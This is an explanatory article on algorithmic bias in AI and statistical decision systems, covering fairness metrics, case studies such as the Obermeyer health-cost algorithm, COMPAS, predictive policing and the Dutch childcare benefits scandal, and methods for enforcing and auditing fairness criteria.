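# Algorithmic bias and discrimination in AI systems: evidence, causes and remedies

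## What algorithmic bias is and how it enters a system

A computer system has algorithmic bias when its errors or outcomes differ systematically between groups of people in a way that is unfair by a stated standard. The bias can occur in any system that scores, ranks or describes people. Examples include software that sorts job applicants, estimates a borrower's risk of default, selects benefit claims for inspection or turns speech into text, and language models, which write about people and answer their questions. Computer scientists, economists, doctors and lawyers study algorithmic bias because such systems are now used in decisions about work, credit, medical care and policing, and one faulty system can repeat the same error across millions of cases.

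A developer can build a biased system without intending to discriminate. The bias may come from the quantity the system predicts, past decisions it copies, too little data on some groups, feedback between its decisions and its data, or how an institution uses its output. These causes can be told apart by the evidence they leave, and each needs a different remedy.

### From records to decisions

Most of these systems make predictions based on records of past cases, which a developer gathers. Each record holds *features*, the facts available at the time of the decision (such as a borrower's income or earlier loans), and a *label*, the outcome that followed (the borrower repaid or defaulted). A learning algorithm searches for the formula that best predicts the label, also called the target, from the features. For a new person, the formula gives a score, often an estimated probability. The institution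 sets a threshold that turns scores into decisions. A bank might refuse everyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 20%, for example. People choose the records, the label and the threshold.

After a language model has learned from text, its developers train it further to shape how it behaves. This stage, called *post-training*, can add bias or reduce it.

A label is often a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one that matters. For example, people use arrests to measure crime. "Proxy" can also mean a variable that stands in for a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods.

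Once the real outcomes are in, every prediction falls into one of four boxes. The numbers below describe an invented group of 100 borrowers.

| | Borrower defaults | Borrower repays |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the borrower as risky | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| System does not flag the borrower | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) |

Twenty of the 100 people default, so the *base rate*, the share of the group for whom the predicted event happens, is 20%. The *false positive rate* is the share the system flags among people for whom the event does not happen, here 10 of 80, or 12.5%. The *false negative rate* is the share it fails to flag among people for whom the event does happen, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people for whom the event happens, here 15 of 25, or 60%.

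*Calibration* means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the event in every group. If borrowers with a score of 0.3 default 30% of the time in one group and 45% of the time in another, the scores are not calibrated. The *impact ratio* compares decisions rather than scores. It is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the bank lends to the 75 unflagged borrowers in the table and to 90 of every 100 in the most favoured group, the impact ratio is 75/90, or 0.83.

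### Difference and discrimination

A gap between groups in any of these numbers is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish whether anyone has suffered discrimination. Where base rates differ, even an accurate system will flag more people in one group than in another. Definitions of bias differ on whether such a gap is enough. In medicine, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* defines bias as any difference in results or performance that may lead to different outcomes between subgroups. The narrower definition adds a standard of fairness, so anyone alleging bias must name that standard.

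Lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) applies the UN Human Rights Committee's definition of discrimination to a Dutch benefits system. That definition covers both forms because it includes distinctions with the "purpose or effect" of impairing the equal enjoyment of rights.

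Justification matters even when a rule openly names a characteristic such as nationality. A state may consider nationality when it reserves financial aid for people with close enough ties to the country. But in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the use of nationality in fraud detection discriminatory because the distinction bore no reasonable and proportionate relation to its aim.

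A *correspondence audit* is one way to test for disparate treatment. Auditors submit applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, such as a name. If the responses differ systematically, the cue caused the difference. The audit doesn't show what in the system produced the difference, and the right fix depends on that.

### The wrong target

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. Because places cost money, the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Outsiders can rarely examine this software, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on the inputs, scores, target and later outcomes of one widely used product, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. A score above the 97th percentile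 automatically put a patient forward for the programme, while one above the 55th sent the case to the patient's own doctor.

The software took no account of race. The bias came from the label, which is the outcome the software was trained to predict. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the developer had chosen to predict the next year's medical spending, which insurance claims record in detail. Sicker patients cost more on average, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that poorer patients face even with insurance, such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination between patients and doctors. Whatever the reasons, a formula that predicts spending accurately will give Black patients lower scores than equally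 ill white patients.

The researchers detected this by checking whether the same scores were calibrated for two outcomes, cost and illness. A score is calibrated across two groups if patients with the same score have the same average outcome in both. The scores were roughly calibrated for cost: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. They were not calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at equal scores. When scores are calibrated for the label used in training but not for what that label is meant to represent, it is a sign that the algorithm is predicting the wrong target.

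In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no predictor has in advance. In a more practical test, they trained new predictors on the same kind of data with different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the predictor was trained on costs and 26.7% Black when it was trained on active chronic conditions. The drawback was that the group chosen by chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by costs.

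The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had the final say over most enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen patients at random from the same score bands, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within those bands.

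The repair changed what the model had to predict but kept the same learning method. Later work has tried to make poorly chosen targets easier to catch. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks developers to consider whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applies a statistical measure to the same choice between cost and illness, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients is enough to pick the less biased label. AI alignment researchers call the general problem a misspecified objective.

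### Past decisions as labels

Hiring data often depends more on opinion than medical spending data does, because the most readily available evidence that a candidate is good is often that someone previously chose a similar candidate. A system trained on such records learns the habits of the people who made those choices.

The standard example is an experimental hiring tool at Amazon. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team there began building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team eventually made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and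 résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon's engineers made the programs neutral to the offending terms. This could not guarantee fair results, because other words among the roughly 50,000 terms the programs considered could serve as proxies for sex. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

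The evidence for this famous case is limited. It comes from five anonymous people, includes no error rates, and does not establish exactly which outcome the models predicted. The tool also had other faults. It often recommended unqualified people, and one source described its results as almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

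A useful sign of this bias is that the model gives weight to features that mark a group but have no bearing on the work. An engineer can find them by changing "women's chess club" to "chess club" and scoring the résumé again. Deleting these features one at a time does not remove the cause. A lasting correction needs a label that does not depend on the old choices, such as results on a work test graded by assessors who don't know who took it. Supervisors' ratings are another possible label, but Obermeyer and colleagues warn that race and gender bias affects those too.

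### Too little data on some groups

A system with an appropriate target and accurate labels can still fail some people because its training data included too few examples of people like them. Speech recognition is a clear example because its output can be checked against a human transcript.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They matched 2,141 audio clips from each group by clip length and the speaker's age and sex. They measured the word error rate, (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words a system substitutes, drops and inserts, and N is the number of words in the human transcript. The average rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. All five systems made more errors for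 Black speakers. The rates ranged from 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers with Microsoft's system, the most accurate, to 0.45 and 0.23 with Apple's. If a transcript with at least half its words wrong is useless, the systems failed on 23% of clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of clips from white speakers, a much larger relative gap than the averages show.

The study traced the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers to the sound of their speech rather than their vocabulary or grammar. A speech recogniser combines an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates what word is likely to come next. Missing vocabulary did not explain the gap, because the systems' known vocabulary covered 98 to 99% of the words each group used. The researchers could not inspect the commercial language models, so they tested three public ones, which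 predicted the Black speakers' word sequences slightly better than the white speakers'. They then compared 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had said exactly the same words. Error rates for the Black speakers were still about twice as high, which left only pronunciation, rhythm and other features of sound to explain the difference.

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models had probably been trained on too little audio from Black speakers, but they had to infer this because the companies' training data were not public. Region may also explain part of the gap, since the white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States. However, errors rose with the number of features of African American Vernacular English in a person's speech. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers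 used few of these features, the median error rate was 0.20, close to the figures for the white speakers in California.

The general sign of this kind of bias is an error rate that rises as people differ more from the typical training example, and that stays high when other factors are held equal. The remedy is to collect more recordings of the speakers a system serves badly and to publish error rates for each group. Face analysis has had a similar problem. The 2020 figures can't be taken as error rates for today's products. Testing has since moved into particular settings. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) evaluated speech recognition on Black and white patients' conversations with nurses in home healthcare.

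### Feedback

More data does not correct bias when the system's own decisions determine which data are collected. Predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, is the best-studied example.

In a hypothetical city, districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but the police happen to have recorded 12 offences in A and 10 in B. There is one patrol a day, which always goes to the district with more recorded offences and finds one offence wherever it goes. On the first day it goes to A, and the count becomes 13 to 10. B's count stays at 10 because no patrol ever goes there, while A's reaches 42 after 30 days and 112 after 100. A's share of recorded crime has then risen from 55% to 92%, even though both districts still have the same amount of crime.

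Real allocation rules are less crude. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a rule in which the chance of sending the patrol to a district equals that district's share of the records. The paper models this as drawing a ball from an urn, where each colour represents a district, then putting the ball back and adding another of the same colour if the patrol finds an offence. If both districts have equal crime, their long-run shares settle at random values that depend on the starting counts, rather than at one half each. With starting counts of 12 and 10, the first district's share usually ends up between a third and three quarters. The result is worse when crime is unequal. If patrols find an offence on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the process eventually sends every patrol to the second, although a split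 proportional to crime would give it about 52%.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the practical danger in 2016 by simulating the use of PredPol, a commercial policing program, against drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use from public health data. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) notes that the program's predictions drifted away from that estimate and would have sent police back to the same predominantly Black neighbourhoods. The simulation does not measure what any police force did, but it shows how to test police records for bias, by comparing them with a measure of crime that does not depend on where patrols go.

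Ensign and colleagues also found a correction. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police should keep only one in ten of the offences that patrols discover there, and nine in ten of those they discover in B. The expected number of new records is then 0.09 times the crime rate in each district (0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B), so the records grow in proportion to crime. In their simulation of two Oakland districts, the busier one's fair share of patrols was 56.7%. The uncorrected process sent it all the patrols, and the corrected one sent it close to 56.7%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

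The proof assumes that both patrols' discoveries and residents' reports track true crime, which Ensign and colleagues themselves doubt. The correction also needs some patrols in every district. In the example with one daily patrol, it would have no effect until the police changed the rule and visited B. Similar loops may arise in lending and hiring, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. They may also arise with scores such as COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, because nobody learns whether a person kept in prison would have reoffended if released.

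### What an institution does with the score

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal combined a discriminatory input with harsh handling of the people the system selected. The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the amount later. In 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, adopted a risk classification model to find incorrect applications. According to Amnesty International, the authorities developed the model from past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect. The model added up points for several dozen risk factors. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship scored higher on it. The government objected that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This objection is weak because a model can treat all people without Dutch citizenship worse than Dutch citizens without distinguishing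 between foreign nationalities.

The system approved low-risk applications automatically. Applications with the highest risk scores went to a civil servant for manual review, with no explanation of why the model had selected them, and the family's payments were suspended as soon as its application was selected. Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the mistake. They could reclaim everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. Parents labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 were also found, without any check, to have acted with deliberate intent or gross negligence, and so lost the right to repay in instalments. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them an incentive to seize funds whether or not the accusation was right.

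Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. Amnesty International therefore does not attribute all the harm to the algorithm. Tens of thousands of parents and children suffered from the policy as a whole, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data, and later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over a wider blacklist of suspected fraudsters, as DutchNews (2022) reported. The tax office said it stopped using dual-nationality data in the model in October 2018 and had deleted the data by mid-2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

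A check of the model's accuracy would have missed most of this. Finding it required looking at what reviewers knew when they opened a file, how often they overturned a flag, and how a wrong flag affected the family. Removing citizenship from the model ends one case of disparate treatment. The other remedies are administrative: reasons for each selection, proof of intent before a penalty, repayment in proportion to the error, and no revenue target. England had a shorter-lived example of problems with institutional use in 2020, when the exam regulator replaced cancelled A-level exams with a formula that drew on each school's past results. The formula lowered about two in five of the grades that teachers had proposed, and the regulator abandoned it within days of the protests.

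Some Dutch advisers no longer think better procedures are enough. In May 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (NL Times, 2026).

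## Choosing a fairness criterion and enforcing it

Judging whether a difference is unfair requires a fairness criterion, a rule about which numbers should be equal across groups. Several reasonable criteria conflict with each other. Much of the research on this conflict grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, an American score from 1 to 10 that estimates a person's risk of reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

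In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people. Among those who did, it failed to flag 28.0% of Black people and 47.7% of white people. The journalists concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

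Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that these were the wrong rates to compare. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and the groups were close on that measure, with 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffending. The scores were also roughly calibrated. ProPublica answered that the score looks very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal.

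ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on faulty data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had correctly dropped people scored after 1 April 2014 who had not reoffended, because two years had not yet passed, but had kept 998 people scored after that date who had reoffended. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates stay the same, since they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's defence looks weaker, because the positive predictive value drops to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants, which means that about half the people COMPAS flagged were not rearrested within two years.

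### Why the criteria conflict

The two sides were measuring different things, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that simple arithmetic ties them together. In a group of N people with base rate p, the event happens to pN people. The system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people for whom the event does not happen gives the false positive rate:

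FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table applies the formula to two invented groups of 1,000 people. Its last row shows the result for group A if the system must match group B's false positive rate without changing PPV.

| | Correct flags | False flags | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
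| Group A, base rate 50% | 350 | 150 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Group B, base rate 30% | 210 | 90 | 70% | 30% | 12.9% |
| Group A with B's FPR | 150 | 64 | 70% | 70% | 12.9% |

The system now misses 350 of the 500 people in group A for whom the event happens, up from 150. Keeping A's false negative rate at 30% would require raising A's positive predictive value to about 84%. That would take a better predictor for group A, and the probability that a flagged person experiences the event would then differ between groups.

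Chouldechova's formula concerns yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people for whom the event happens, and the same average score in both groups among people for whom it does not. A score can meet all three only if it predicts every case perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires data that come close to one of those two exceptions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist.

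These results do not establish which criterion is right, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. The results also do not show that COMPAS was fair, or that base rates taken from arrest records reflect how people behaved. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) tests how much a gap between arrest records and behaviour could matter. It supposes that white defendants reoffended as often as the records show for Black defendants, but that the police missed the additional reoffending. Even then, the two error rates could not both have been equal between the groups at the threshold studied.

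The theorems also don't specify how large the conflict is. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived a formula for its size when scores are calibrated for the population as a whole. The formula takes a weighted sum of miscalibration between groups and the gap in their average scores among people with the same outcome. This sum must equal the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how much the mix of groups differs between outcomes. In the example above, group A makes up 62.5% of the people for whom the event happens and 41.7% of the rest, a difference of 0.208. With a mean squared error of 0.20, the total is 0.042, and halving the error halves the total. A more accurate score therefore leaves less unfairness to distribute. However, the formula lets unfairness in one direction cancel unfairness in the other, and a person harmed by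 it has no reason to accept that offset.

The most useful guide to choosing a fairness criterion is what happens to the people an algorithm flags. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives defendants with high scores longer penalties. If a high score added 12 months, Black defendants in ProPublica's data who did not reoffend would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who did not, which is a strong reason to care about false positives. Where a flag brings extra help, as in the hospital programme in the previous section, missed cases matter more. *Demographic parity*, which requires equal selection rates across groups, makes more sense in hiring or admissions than in predicting crime. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues that unequal error rates may also affect people's incentives to apply for a job or invest in the skills for it. Bambauer and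 Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that policy documents on AI rarely explain how to choose between competing versions of fairness.

### Enforcing a criterion

A developer can enforce a criterion through the training data, the training objective or the thresholds.

The simplest change to the data is to reweight it, a method Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed in 2012. In the example above, the event happens to 40% of all 2,000 people. If each event in group A counts as 0.8 of a record and each event in group B as 1.33, with matching adjustments to the other records, both groups have a weighted base rate of 40%. But the reweighted data no longer match the real population, so the model's probabilities may be wrong for that population. Apparent parity can also be misleading. Narla, whose experiment appears below, cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data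 seemed to produce parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

Developers can also change the training objective to penalise unfairness. In adversarial debiasing, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, a second model learns to predict a person's group from the first model's prediction, and training penalises the first model whenever the second is correct. This pushes the first model towards demographic parity if the second receives only the prediction, and towards equal error rates if it also receives the true outcome. The method usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and it requires control over training, which institutions that buy software from a vendor rarely have.

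Thresholds are easier to change because the model stays as it is. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out the standard method for *equalised odds*, their name for equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also calls this criterion "separation". Each possible threshold gives a group one pair of error rates. The method finds a pair that every group can reach, and where no single threshold produces it for a group, the system chooses at random between two thresholds. The result can be no better than the score achieves for the group it predicts worst, so decisions for other groups may be less accurate than the score would allow.

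This works best when the original gap is large. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a widely used threshold tool in eight evaluations in areas such as lending, criminal justice and education. The tool narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had exceeded 20 percentage points, and widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been under 5 points. The five failures among the large gaps all reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on data the model had not trained on. The sample is small and includes one dataset twice, but developers would be wise to measure the gap before trying to correct it. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments, many fairness corrections mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, and corrections that reduced accuracy tended to increase total unfairness.

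Group-specific thresholds also create a legal problem. The institution has to look at a person's race or sex, and may then refuse one applicant and accept another with the same score, which on its face is disparate treatment. American courts apply heightened scrutiny when a government body classifies people by race, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. In 2023 the US Supreme Court also barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. But Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the law permits some uses of protected characteristics, and that developers often overestimate the barrier and so miss chances to make their systems more accurate and fairer.

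### The case for a single threshold

Some critics object to equalising error rates even where it is legal. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply the same threshold to everyone, set by weighing the decision's benefits against its harms. For example, if preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain people whose risk of committing one is at least 50%.

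Such a rule will usually produce unequal error rates even if every risk estimate is exactly right. Suppose everyone has either a 10% or a 60% risk, and the 60% group includes 500 of 1,000 people in one community and 200 of 1,000 in another. A court that detains everyone above 50% has a false positive rate of 31% in the first community and 10% in the second, even though it treats equally risky people identically. To equalise the rates by detaining more people, it would have to detain about 185 people in the second community whose risk is only 10%. Error rates reflect how risk is distributed far from the threshold as well as how the court treats people near it. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

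They also criticise two other common standards. Hiding a protected characteristic from the model can do harm. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a score that ignores sex exaggerates women's risk. Calibration is too easy to satisfy. A bank could score applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, and produce calibrated scores that shut out creditworthy people in poorer areas. In a 2023 expansion of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that many formal criteria typically lead to policies that are worse on every goal the decision-maker has. In their college admissions example, the criteria produce a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than one the college could have chosen by pursuing those goals directly.

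Hellman accepts that a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is not itself unfair, but holds that it gives good reason to suspect unfairness. The single threshold also depends on the demanding assumptions that the risk estimates are accurate for everyone and that an error harms each person equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest data can overstate the risk posed by minority defendants, and that the harm from errors may differ between groups. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness build in the interests of the decision-maker, such as a lender's profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare.

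The infra-marginality argument is a convincing reason not to make equal error rates a fixed requirement, but it isn't a reason to stop measuring them. A large gap should prompt a check of the labels, the features and the harm from each kind of error. The argument justifies the gap only if those checks find no problems.

### What group rates miss

A system can produce equal rates across groups and still treat individuals unfairly. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that similar people should receive similar decisions. Under their criterion, the difference between two people's treatment should be no larger than the difference between the people themselves. To apply it, someone must first decide how to measure similarity for the task, and most of the moral disagreement is about that decision.

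Matt Kusner and colleagues defined *counterfactual fairness* in 2017 using a model of cause and effect. A decision meets this standard if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with everything that group membership affects changed as well. According to *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, a prediction fails the standard if any variable is sensitive to the protected characteristic. Applying the standard also requires a causal model, which the available data often cannot confirm. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove that one prominent definition of fairness would force a college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

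Checking race and sex separately can miss discrimination against combinations of the two. Suppose equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women apply for a job, and the employer hires all the white men and Black women but nobody else. Half the applicants of each race and half of each sex get the job, so neither check shows a disparity. In 2018, Michael Kearns and colleagues used this kind of example to argue for testing a large set of overlapping subgroups, and designed an algorithm that searches for the subgroup a system treats worst. The search can be computationally hard, and small subgroups give unreliable estimates.

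All these criteria judge a decision when it is made, but Lydia Liu and colleagues showed in 2018 that meeting one can later harm the people it is meant to help. If repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, lending to people with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying will lower their average score. A bank that approves such loans to meet demographic parity may leave the disadvantaged group worse off. Demographic parity can also improve the group's position, depending on how many extra loans the bank makes and who receives them.

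Some critics think the deeper problem is that these criteria describe only the model. Andrew Selbst and colleagues argued in 2019 that fairness is a property of the whole social system, including the officials who read a score and the institution that acts on it. A risk score with equal error rates can still produce unequal detention if judges follow it for one group and override it for another. Green (2021) similarly argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that formal methods analyse a decision in isolation and so miss the wider injustice around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also covers "non-comparative" complaints, which do not compare groups. For example, a defendant may object to being jailed on a prediction at all, even if the court's mistakes are spread evenly across groups. No error rate resolves that objection, but a court that keeps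 using scores still has to decide which errors to reduce.

### Comparison with human judges

A biased score may still be better than the decisions it would replace, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to human decision-makers too. The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). It covers 758,027 defendants in New York City whose cases came before judges for pretrial release decisions between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk from age, current charges and criminal record, but not race or sex.

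The main obstacle was again the missing outcomes of people kept in jail. Judges in the same courthouse receive similar cases, but some release many more people than others. The researchers therefore took defendants whom lenient judges had released, so their outcomes were known, and used the model to select which of them would have been jailed if the release rate had matched that of stricter judges. The model did better than the stricter judges.

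In a broader simulation, the model could either reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. It achieved most of this gain even when it also had to reduce racial disparities in jailing.

The larger figures rest on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. Judges may also have reasonable aims that the model leaves out, such as preventing violence or keeping a parent at home. Above all, the simulation replaces judges, whereas courts usually give judges a score and let them decide. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied that arrangement in Kentucky, which made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Releases rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned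 to their old habits. Once she accounted for regional trends, the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

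## Auditing a deployed system and applying the law

To check whether a system already in use meets a chosen fairness criterion, an auditor needs access to the system's decisions. The auditor then decides which groups to compare and which decisions to count together, computes selection or error rates, tests whether the gaps could be due to chance, and repeats the work when the system changes. In the first large study of hiring software in use, the choice of which decisions to count together reversed the result.

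### Access and the unit of analysis

Outsiders rarely have enough information to audit a hiring system. A correspondence audit needs no one's cooperation, but it records only the employer's reply and cannot separate the software's effect from the recruiter's. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other firms. Their agreement with pymetrics protected its confidential information but gave it no power to edit or veto the findings. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

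Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. A good candidate was therefore one who resembled the employer's earlier hires, although pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model. The software recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. It did not recommend the other 41.8% of applications, and the employer would probably reject these without human review.

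American regulators use the *four-fifths rule* as a rule of thumb for such data. An impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of *adverse impact*, a gap in selection large enough to call for justification. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes. The company's own researchers had reached the same conclusion.

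But people apply for particular jobs, and the federal guidelines assess each job separately. Suppose a vendor screens for a warehouse and a bank that receive the same number of applicants, half of them Black and half white. The warehouse model recommends 70% of Black and 50% of white applicants, and the bank model recommends 35% of Black and 55% of white applicants. Across both employers, each group has a recommendation rate of 52.5%, but the impact ratio for Black applicants at the bank is 0.64.

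Bommasani and colleagues tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

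### Separating a gap from chance

A low impact ratio can be an accident when few people apply. The usual check divides the gap between two selection rates by the variation that chance would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if the absolute value of z is at least 1.96. If an employer selects 12 of 30 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants, the impact ratio is 0.67 but z is only 1.93. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, z rises to 2.73. A small employer can therefore fail the four-fifths rule without a statistically significant gap, while at a very large employer even a ratio of 0.95 may be significant.

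When an audit tests hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions at or below 5%. Without it, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants, rather than 10.6%. The uncorrected figure still matters to an employer, since a regulator may investigate one position without testing the rest.

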